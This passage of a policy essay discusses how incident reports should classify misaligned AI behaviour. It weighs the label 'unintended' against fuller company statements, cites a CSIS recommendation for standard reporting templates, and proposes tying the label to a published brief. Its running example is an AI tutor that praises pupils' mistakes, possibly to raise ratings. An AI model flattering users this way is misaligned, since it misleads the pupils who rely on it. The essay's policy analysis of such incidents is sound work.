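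The proposal also has drawbacks. A company that admits it knew about a harmful behaviour and accepted it gives a plaintiff some of the evidence for a lawsuit, so its lawyers will prefer the word "unintended", which avoids that admission. Companies will tend to publish voluntary statements when the facts are flattering. If the statements are compulsory, some companies may examine their models less closely so that they have less to admit. Requiring companies to list what they did not test for would help, because suspicious gaps would then be visible.

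The reasons for keeping the word are mostly practical. CSIS recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, develop common templates for classifying and reporting misaligned behaviour. A template needs categories that people can apply quickly and consistently. The teacher who sends in twenty transcripts of a tutor praising mistakes cannot know whether the company's staff had noticed, or how they thought the praise affected ratings. Even the company may not know for weeks, because its staff remember different things. A report that had to wait for those answers would arrive too late to warn other schools.

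A simple category also lets regulators count reports to see whether a type of failure is becoming more common, which they can't do with detailed descriptions of each company's state of mind. "Unintended" at least separates an AI tutor that misleads pupils by itself from one that somebody deliberately set up to mislead them, and the two cases call for different responses.

These are good reasons to have a category, but it does not have to be called "unintended". The person filling in the form can usually judge only one of the five senses, whether the behaviour is contrary to the brief, and only if the company has published its brief. A form could ask about that directly. It would also need an option for behaviour that the brief does not cover. Otherwise, two copies of a model discussing the cosmos would have to be recorded as either a failure or a success.

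The company could give the fuller statement later, because only it has the facts. The two proposals can therefore work together. One suits the first report of an incident, when nobody knows much, and the other suits the developer's explanation, when "unintended" alone leaves out most of what people want to know. If a form keeps the word because it is familiar, it should define it as "contrary to the published brief" and say that ticking the box does not clear anyone of blame.

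This arrangement depends on the brief being specific and dated. A brief that promises only a "helpful and engaging" tutor rules out almost nothing, and a company that writes its brief after the teacher's transcripts arrive can rule out whatever they contain.
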